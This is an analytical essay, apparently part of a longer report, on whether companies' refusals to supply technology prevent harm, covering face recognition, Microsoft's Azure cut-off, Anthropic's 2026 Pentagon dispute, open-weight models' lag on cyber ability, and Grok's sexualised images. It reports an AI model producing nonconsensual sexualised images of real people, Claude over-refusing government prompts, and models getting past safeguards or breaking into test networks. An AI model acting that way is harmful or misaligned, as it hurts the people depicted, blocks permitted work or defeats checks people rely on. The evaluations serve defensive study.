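Three large companies withdrew from police face recognition within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. IBM announced on June 8 that it no longer sold general-purpose face recognition. On June 10, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition, its image-analysis service, for a year, and it later extended the suspension indefinitely. On June 11, Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until Congress regulated it.

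The same protests were putting pressure on all three companies, so each might have acted without the others' example. They also gave up little business. Microsoft said that it had no police customers for the technology, and Amazon had only a few that were publicly known. Specialist suppliers such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI already served much of the market and stayed in it. Clearview's chief executive said in 2023 that his company had run nearly a million searches for American police.

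Clearview's product was in some ways more intrusive than Amazon's. Amazon's customers searched their own collections of photographs, such as mugshots, while Clearview's customers searched billions of pictures the company had copied from the internet. But hundreds of police agencies had tried Clearview before June 2020, so the withdrawals can't have caused most of its growth.

If the three companies had much influence, it was probably on lawmakers. Portland, Oregon, banned police face recognition that September, and Vermont restricted it in October. But San Francisco had banned it a year before the companies acted, and the protests affected legislators as well as executives. Congress passed no national law in the next five years, so Microsoft's condition remained unmet. In 2023, IBM signed a contract to build a biometric system, including face matching, for the British government.

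Because Amazon's suspension applied to only one kind of customer, it also left others free to use Rekognition for similar purposes. In early 2024 the Israeli military uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians in order to use it, according to a Guardian investigation described in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

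On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The archive held up to 8,000 terabytes in the Netherlands. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate and disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services on September 25. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees that the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians anywhere.

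Unit 8200 had apparently moved the data out of the Netherlands by then. Intelligence sources cited in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* said the unit did this within days of the August article and planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Amazon and the Israeli military did not respond to questions about this, so the destination is unconfirmed. If the sources are right, Unit 8200 began replacing Microsoft because of the publicity, about seven weeks before Microsoft refused.

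A senior Israeli defence source told The Jerusalem Post that the decision caused no harm to operations, and military officials said that the unit had backed up its data in advance, according to Lawfare. Those officials were unlikely to admit to a gap in their surveillance. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, an October 2026 report, describes Microsoft's restrictions as complicating an American prosecution that relies on six recordings. This is a faint sign of disruption, but it is little evidence of what the unit could still do.

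Amazon could replace Microsoft without entering a new market because it and Google had held Israel's main government cloud contract since 2021. The Guardian later reported that the contract barred both companies from cutting Israel off for breaking their terms of service. A customer that worries about refusals can try to rule them out before it depends on a supplier, or it can build its own systems. In November 2026, Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, warned against relying on foreign AI companies, according to The Jerusalem Post.

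Microsoft stopped only a small part of its Israeli military business. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a campaign group of Microsoft workers welcomed the decision as unprecedented but complained that the vast majority of the contract remained intact. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirmed that the company still supplied Israel's defense ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation. Microsoft also promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts and opened a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. Those changes could prevent more harm than the cut-off did, because a supplier that declines a project at the start doesn't leave the customer with a working system to move to another supplier.

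Microsoft also had trouble finding out what it was supplying. It does not look at customers' data in such investigations, and Smith thanked the Guardian for information it could not have obtained itself. Amazon also said that it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud. Drug makers had the same problem when states hid their purchases. An AI developer can enforce a refusal of one particular use only if it can detect that use.

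### Comparing the cases

| What was withdrawn | Substitute | Delay | Quality or price of the substitute | Did others follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiopental, 2011 | Pentobarbital | Months in most active states | Similar | Yes, many drug makers |
| Pentobarbital and other drugs, from 2011 | Compounded drugs, midazolam, nitrogen | Months to over ten years | Often much dearer; midazolam weaker | Yes, but not compounding pharmacies |
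| Abortions in Italy | Other doctors and regions | Longer waits, sometimes over four weeks | Free, apart from travel | Yes, most gynaecologists |
| Google's work on Maven, 2018 | Palantir, Amazon, Microsoft | None known | Unknown | No main competitor |
| Police face recognition, 2020 | Specialists already selling it | None | Clearview's more intrusive | Three large companies, but not the specialists |
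| Azure services for Unit 8200, 2025 | Reportedly Amazon | None known | No harm to operations, say officials | No public sign |

Only the drug refusals caused long delays, because a handful of manufacturers made something that prisons could not easily produce and regulators restricted the alternatives. Germany's leverage over fighter parts came from the same kind of scarcity. The technology companies had able competitors and wealthy government customers. A refusal to supply AI will probably cause a long delay only if the refusing company has a lead like the drug manufacturers', or if its competitors also have reasons not to supply it.

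South Carolina's 13 years without an execution show that a substitute doesn't always arrive promptly, and Maven shows that a prominent refusal doesn't always persuade rivals. But case histories can't show how often either happens, or what would have happened without the refusal. Even a long delay may have causes other than the refusal, as the comparison between Texas and other states suggests.

The choice of cases also biases the evidence. A refusal tends to become famous when the product already exists, the customer is powerful and employees protest. Such a customer usually has the means to find a substitute. If a developer quietly declines a small customer's proposal and nobody else takes it up, journalists may have nothing to report. Suppose that 50 of 100 refusals prevent a use. If the public hears about 10% of the successes and 40% of the failures, it will know of five successes and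 20 failures and conclude that refusals work 20% of the time.

The bias can also run the other way, because campaigners publicise their victories. A fairer sample would include every request that a supplier declined over several years and what each customer did next. Suppliers know at least which requests they declined, but they rarely publish this information.

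## Anthropic's refusal to the US military in 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better documented than most refusals because two lawsuits disclosed emails, contract terms and internal memos that suppliers and customers usually keep private. According to the record, the Pentagon also told Anthropic in person that its refusal would not matter because a competitor would supply the capability anyway.

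### From contract to ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Military users had a version called Claude Gov, with looser terms than the commercial one. They could use it for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but its terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

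Anthropic could not enforce either limit. It could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. So Anthropic was withholding only its permission for the two uses, because the Pentagon already had the model that might perform them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

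Amodei defended the surveillance limit by arguing that the law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He also offered to work with the Pentagon to make autonomous weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. One of those vendors, Elon Musk's xAI, had just agreed to supply its Grok models for classified work on the Pentagon's terms.

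Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The second threat is hard to reconcile with his remark about other vendors, because a customer with an equal substitute has little reason to force a company to sell.

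Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then applied the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI had reached its own agreement to supply models for classified work.

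Anthropic received formal notice of the label on March 4. That same morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### How long the switch took

The Pentagon could not replace Claude at once, even with a presidential order and several willing suppliers. On March 6, officials ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days, by September 2. On March 17, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Pentagon slightly overran its deadline. On September 10, 196 days after the refusal, Michael estimated that about 90% of classified systems had switched.

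Michael said work on Palantir's Maven Smart System had moved "months ago". In October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude altogether, although the BBC's sources disputed the timing for Maven. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both Sankar and Michael had reasons to describe the switch as easy.

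There is also little evidence on how good the substitutes are. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Another official told Vincent that he paid for Claude at home, where he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But he blamed this more on features those systems lacked, such as the ability to build AI agents, than on the models.

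The government also kept seeking Anthropic's newest technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so one part of the department was apparently installing an Anthropic model while others were removing one.

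The six or seven months are the time the Pentagon needed to remove a supplier it had decided to expel. None of these dates measures how long it would take to replace Anthropic for the uses it refused, because the Pentagon was moving work that Anthropic was willing to continue, such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. Amodei had offered to keep Claude available for as long as necessary and to help with a handover.

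The delay for the refused uses could have been shorter, since a new project has no old software to rewrite and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. It could have been longer if a weapon needed years of testing. For mass domestic surveillance, there may have been nothing to delay, because OpenAI reported that the Pentagon considered it illegal and had no plans for it. If that is right, Anthropic's refusal prevented no surveillance in those months, but the Pentagon gave up nothing it wanted by leaving the limit in place.

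The switch will probably make future refusals less effective, because the Pentagon now has several suppliers on its classified networks and can more easily replace a company that refuses. Michael said that depending on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI claimed to share two red lines with Anthropic and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It published parts of the contract and of an amendment dated March 2 in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

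| | Anthropic's existing terms | OpenAI's contract, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where existing rules require human control |
| Where the model runs | On government and contractor systems | In the cloud only |
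| The developer's means of checking | None | Its own filters and security-cleared staff |

The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it prohibits little that the Pentagon's own rules allow. The contract also cites a 2023 directive that requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons but does not ban them. OpenAI responds that the contract fixes today's rules in place, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing its policy. The published wording supports this best for the directive, which it cites by date. Elsewhere it refers more generally to "applicable law".

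The original surveillance clause ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The amendment extended the limit to personal data bought from commercial sources, which Amodei had pointed out as a gap four days earlier. Critics still objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", which could permit a search aimed at foreigners that also covers large numbers of Americans.

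OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service. But OpenAI did not quote a clause containing this assurance, and a new agreement could allow those agencies to use the service. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's "muddled messaging" that week had raised more questions about how readily it would do what the government wanted. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the reported safeguards "safety theater".

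OpenAI has the better argument on enforcement. Its filters and staff might detect a forbidden use, whereas Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to keep its word. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need to run the model on board, which its cloud-only contract rules out. That offers some protection, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a networked weapon.

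Anthropic's terms therefore protect better against harmful uses that the Pentagon considers lawful, while OpenAI's arrangement protects better against breaches of rules that both sides accept. Amodei was mainly worried about lawful uses, and for those the most permissive supplier matters more than OpenAI does. If one contract excludes a use, the Pentagon can turn to a company that has accepted all lawful uses without exceptions.

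### Who should decide

The Pentagon's case rests partly on democratic authority. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what the military may do, and Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" having a veto. The two exceptions were narrow, but someone still had to decide which programmes counted as mass surveillance or autonomous warfare. Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exemption, an arrangement commanders could hardly plan around.

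The Pentagon also argued that Claude might fail in the middle of an operation because of its safety training. A similar but milder problem occurred in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The reliability argument is stronger against a model trained to refuse than against a contract clause, because a clause cannot make software stop. The Pentagon tests each version of Claude before using it, and Anthropic cannot change that version afterwards. The government's lawyers replied that the company could secretly build its moral views into a model beforehand. Tests might miss this, but that is true of any developer's model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" systems.

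Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, took the argument about authority further in March. He argued that if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei predicts, no government can let a private company decide how it may use the technology, however good the company's intentions. This is a plausible forecast of how governments will behave, but it proves less as a moral argument, because a government's right to choose its weapons does not give every company a duty to build them. Congress can impose such a duty by law, and Hegseth considered using the Defense Production Act, but chose to punish Anthropic instead.

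Anthropic could argue that it had claimed very little control. According to Amodei, it had never objected to a particular military operation, and to the company's knowledge the two exceptions had not delayed the military's use of Claude. It also accepted that the Pentagon could use another supplier. Its position on surveillance is weaker because it seems inconsistent. The limit protects only Americans, and Anthropic supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so people in other countries may wonder why their privacy counts for less. If the real problem is outdated law, one company's contract doesn't change the law for other suppliers.

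OpenAI argued that the military needs good AI and that developers can make it safer by staying involved. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies, and it opposed labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This approach had mixed results in the first week. OpenAI obtained the amendment within three days, but Hegseth formally applied the label the next day. In Hirschman's terms, Anthropic's exit may also have strengthened OpenAI's voice, because the Pentagon had just expelled the only company whose model was already running on its classified networks.

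### Two courts, two explanations

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the company had to challenge each label in a different court. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended one label, along with Trump's ban and the order to contractors. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other label. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

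On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. The two limits had been in place for two years without anyone treating them as a security risk, and officials first raised the possibility of a label after the dispute reached the press. In his memo, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, but Lin did not think it had shown this.

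On September 25 the Washington court upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation and cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", Reuters reported. In its April order, the same court had attributed the label to the refusal itself, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

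Both rulings can take effect because the labels rest on different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the wider federal ban and the order to contractors remain blocked. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full Washington court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse considers a rehearing likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

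Which explanation prevails matters to other developers. If Lin is right, the law protects a company that refuses and publicly explains why, though the Pentagon may still buy elsewhere. If the Washington ruling stands, a company that declines a single lawful use could lose all of its business with the Pentagon, including products that reach the military through other contractors. A company with large defence revenues would then need a much better chance of preventing harm for refusal to make sense.

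### Costs, reactions and their causes

The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic told the court it expected the punishment to cost it billions of dollars in total revenue in 2026, and 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries, and one partner had switched to another model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The revenue figures were forecasts by a party to the lawsuit, and Lin's March order limited the damage.

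Some customers left because they read the ban broadly. Defence start-ups were replacing Claude within days because they were "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements", the investor Alexander Harstrick said, according to Capital Brief. The government's lawyers later told Lin that the label she was reviewing did not stop contractors from using Claude for other clients, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic therefore lost business from contractors and civilian agencies because the government retaliated, and partly because Hegseth announced the retaliation so sweepingly. It would not have lost that business if the military had simply switched to another supplier.

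Consumers reacted quickly. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on February 28, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, and Claude went to the top of Apple's download chart. Altman admitted that OpenAI's hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". But deleting a free app requires very little of a user, and people were responding to OpenAI's timing and Trump's attack on Anthropic as well as to the refusal.

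Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the deal. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Retired military officers, 149 former judges and several technology trade associations also filed in support. Much of this support is evidence of alarm about the punishment. A trade association, for example, can object to a supplier being blacklisted without a hearing and have no view on autonomous weapons.

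It is harder to tell how much the refusal affected policy, since OpenAI's amendment also followed days of criticism from its own users and staff. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to restrict both of the disputed uses. The refusal gave her a clear case to cite and, through the publicity, an audience. If Congress passed such a bill, it would also bind xAI and OpenAI, which Anthropic's contract could not do.

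If Anthropic had kept the argument private, it might have kept the contract with some version of its two limits, and Claude might still be on the Pentagon's classified networks. Lin thought the record plausibly showed that officials would still have made a deal with Anthropic after publicly punishing it, and the emails about contract language continued until March 4. But if it had done so privately, Anthropic would have had no way to check whether the Pentagon observed the limits, and few people outside the talks would have known about the dispute.

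## How soon rivals match an AI capability that is withheld

The Pentagon could replace Claude within months because other companies had already trained comparable models. When a developer withholds a capability from everyone, how soon a rival can supply it depends mainly on how far behind the rivals are. Several organisations now measure that gap.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

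Most of these measurements compare open-weight models with the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. For dangerous uses, open-weight models matter most as substitutes, because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can withdraw the models once they are released.

The usual calculation takes an open model's test score and looks for the first closed model that scored at least as high:

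lag = release date of the open model − date a closed model first reached that score

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It scored 51 on a general index of ability, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then scored 60, and the calculation can't show how long open models will take to get there. A lag measures how quickly rivals matched something older.

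Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the newest estimate for cyber ability, based on scoring Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on an index built by the research group Epoch AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a slightly shorter lag in mid-2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) provide estimates for other abilities.

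| Ability tested | Open-weight models | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Best models, as of October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General | Best models, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | Models tested by September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
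| Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests. AISI gave each model 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. In the simulation, it did worse than a second-tier closed model released seven months earlier.

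A single score is also imprecise. In Epoch AI's general index, the open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, below Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier. But the margin of error on Kimi's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi. An average over several models is more reliable. Half a year is a reasonable summary of the lag in cyber ability, but a difference of a month or two is too small to mean much.

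### Why the lag for a dangerous use may differ

An average score can hide a large gap on the hardest step, which may be the one that matters. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the same company, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But the test gives credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker take over the target. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

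Gaps like this can close quickly. Four weeks after Kimi K3 came out, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and reported a score of 54% on the same test, more than double GLM-5.2's score, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models at exploiting flaws.

The simulated networks are also easier to attack than most real ones. They have no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. A model that finishes the simulation may therefore be of limited use against a well-defended company. If so, the real replacement delay is longer than estimates based on the scores.

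Hardware delays some users too, so a criminal group that can rent servers has a substitute sooner than an amateur does. GLM-5.3 takes up at least 217 GB, far too much for an ordinary home computer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

Other errors make the lag look too long. AISI did little to draw out the open models' full abilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Open models are also cheaper. One attempt at the network simulation cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so someone with a fixed budget can make many more attempts with the weaker model. And a customer that other closed developers will serve doesn't need to wait for an open model.

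### GPT-2 and Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce disinformation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August. Two graduate students from Brown University published their own copy of the full model that August, six months after the announcement, using about $50,000 worth of computing time. OpenAI released its own full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

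The replacement delay for GPT-2 was therefore about six months, even though the capability was cheap to reproduce and OpenAI had published much of the method. The delay probably prevented little harm, because there seems to have been little to prevent. OpenAI and its partners used the time to study how well people and software could detect machine-written text. OpenAI also set a precedent for releasing models in stages, which may have mattered more than the delay.

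Anthropic's Mythos models are a better test because the danger was clearer. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. It gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic expected the ability to spread and wanted defenders to have a head start.

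OpenAI released a closed rival, GPT-5.5, on April 23, 16 days after the Mythos announcement. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish AISI's company-network simulation, and GPT-5.5 became the second to finish one of the institute's multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But OpenAI had its own safeguards. Like Anthropic, it later required organisations to register before using its most capable models to find and exploit flaws, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. The 16-day delay therefore applied to customers OpenAI was willing to serve, while a criminal group would also have had to get past its checks.

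GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model that anyone seriously compared with Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced it on August 14 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding flaws than the company had planned. Security partners tested it in the meantime. Even so, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Z.ai released the weights on August 28, 143 days after the Mythos announcement.

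It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, treat the two as similar, but a lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos existed. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was the best result Irregular had recorded from an open model, though leading models were still ahead. If GLM-5.3 was weaker than Mythos Preview, the replacement delay was longer than 143 days.

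The restriction did not cause all of that delay. Anthropic would probably never have published the weights of Mythos Preview. The realistic alternative was to sell access with safeguards, and attackers would have got only the help they could extract despite the safeguards. So the restriction kept less from attackers than five months of full access, unless the safeguards would have been useless.

By the time an open model approached the capability Anthropic had withheld in April, closed developers had made substantial progress toward a more dangerous one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests of OpenAI's newer models on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards turned off, both models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A developer that wants to keep giving defenders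 a head start therefore has to restrict each new model.

### What defenders did with the time

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. How much it helps depends on how quickly they can use that time. In Project Glasswing, defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, but the software becomes safer only as those flaws are fixed.

Fixing flaws has been much slower. By November 2026, Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to a review by the security firm VulnCheck, covered by Infosecurity Magazine. After seven months, about 4% were listed as fixed. The true share may be higher because maintainers don't always report fixes promptly, and they probably fix the worst flaws first.

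A fix protects users only once they install it, and attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in six releases of the Firefox browser after the fixes were public but before users received them, for roughly $1,000 each. Supplying fixes faster can therefore briefly increase the danger unless updates also reach users faster.

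Suppose unrestricted access to a model would cause 100 units of harm a year. A five-month delay would prevent about 42 units once. If defenders permanently fix 4% of vulnerabilities during the delay, and all vulnerabilities are equally dangerous, they prevent another 4 units in each later year. If they fix half, they prevent 50 units a year. When patching is slow, most of the benefit comes from postponing the harm.

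Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubted that the delay had prevented much harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. When he wrote, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He expected such a leak to speed up an existing trend in cyberattacks rather than cause the disaster some people had predicted.

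After a wave of critical flaws that people called "Black October", Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He said "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in a successful attack.

His original evidence can't show what a leak in April would have done. Defenders with access to Mythos had been working for almost five months by the time GLM-5.3 came out, so September may have been quiet because of that head start. The surge in reported flaws in October is ambiguous too, because it may mean that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did.

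### When two laboratories find the same thing

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries and the names of the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. Both companies are now moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

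Independent discovery is a strong argument against relying on secrecy. If two laboratories found the weaknesses within months, a third may find them soon, and an intelligence agency might already know about them. The companies acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

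That is a version of the replaceability objection, but the companies use it to defend looking for weaknesses, and they still don't publish the methods. Looking early gives defenders a warning. Publishing an attack wouldn't help an adversary who already has the method, but it would give the method to everyone who hadn't found it, and there may be many of them.

Even a short period of secrecy can be worth having. Suppose the chance that a hostile group finds the weakness is the same in every month, and that the average wait is W years. If defenders need m years to replace the vulnerable systems, the chance that they finish first is

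e^(−m/W)

If rivals take an average of two years to match the method and defenders need three years of work, defenders have a 22% chance of finishing first. If they cut the work to six months, the chance rises to 78%. Even if rivals take an average of six months, defenders who need six months still have a 37% chance, compared with almost none if the method had been public from the start. Withholding the method is therefore worth much more when defenders work quickly. However, withholding can't protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded and could decrypt later.

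Two discoveries don't show how long rivals take to match a withheld capability. The two laboratories have similar methods and some of the most capable models in the world, so others may need much longer. Outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries were days or months apart, because the companies have not released the dates.

Secrecy also prevents cryptographers outside the companies and the government from checking the result or working out which systems are most urgent. Rivals still learn from the announcement that there is something to find, although it would be hard to persuade thousands of organisations to replace their cryptography without telling them why.

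If either company published its method, the other's silence would achieve nothing, just as one supplier can undo everyone else's refusal. A joint announcement at least shows each company that the other is holding back.

### When one large supplier said yes

The effect of refusals can also be seen when a supplier stops refusing. At the end of December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began creating large numbers of sexualised images of real people on the social network X, mostly women who had not consented. Other major chatbots refused such requests. Websites that specialise in fake nude images had existed for years, and 16 of the most popular drew 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, according to a lawsuit by San Francisco's city attorney. If those sites had been full substitutes for Grok, its images would have moved the activity to X without adding much to it.

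The New York Times counted about 312,000 Grok images of all kinds on X in the nine days before Elon Musk promoted the feature on December 31, and 4.4 million in the next nine days. It estimated that at least 1.8 million of the later images were sexualised images of women. Even if every earlier image had been sexualised, the number would have risen almost sixfold. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and a slightly longer period, and estimated three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

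The researcher Genevieve Oh found that over 24 hours in early January, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised or "undressed" images an hour, while five leading specialist sites averaged 79. Even if each of the five produced 79, their total was only about 400 an hour, so most of Grok's users can't have moved from those sites. Her count may have missed images that people made privately on the specialist sites.

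Around January 9, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers, and the Times reported that the number of images then fell significantly. The fall is less well measured than the rise, and nobody appears to have published a comparable count for the specialist sites. A week after the first restriction, X said it would also block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. But when Reuters reporters tested Grok later that month, it still produced sexualised images in response to most of their requests, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined.

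The specialist sites were poor substitutes for Grok because they took more effort to use. Grok was free at first, and millions of people already had it in an app they used every day. It also posted the results in public, where strangers and the women themselves could see them, which probably made many of the images more harmful than private copies would have been. Some of the rise was a fad that Musk had encouraged, and it might have faded without restrictions.

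The episode suggests that other mainstream developers' refusals had been preventing a good deal of harm, even though anyone determined could get the capability elsewhere.

### The marginal risk of answering one request

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds compared with what is already available. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues popularised the term in a 2024 paper on open models, in which they criticised studies of misuse for leaving out that comparison. If a model gives a would-be attacker the same facts as the first page of a web search, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if the danger is serious.

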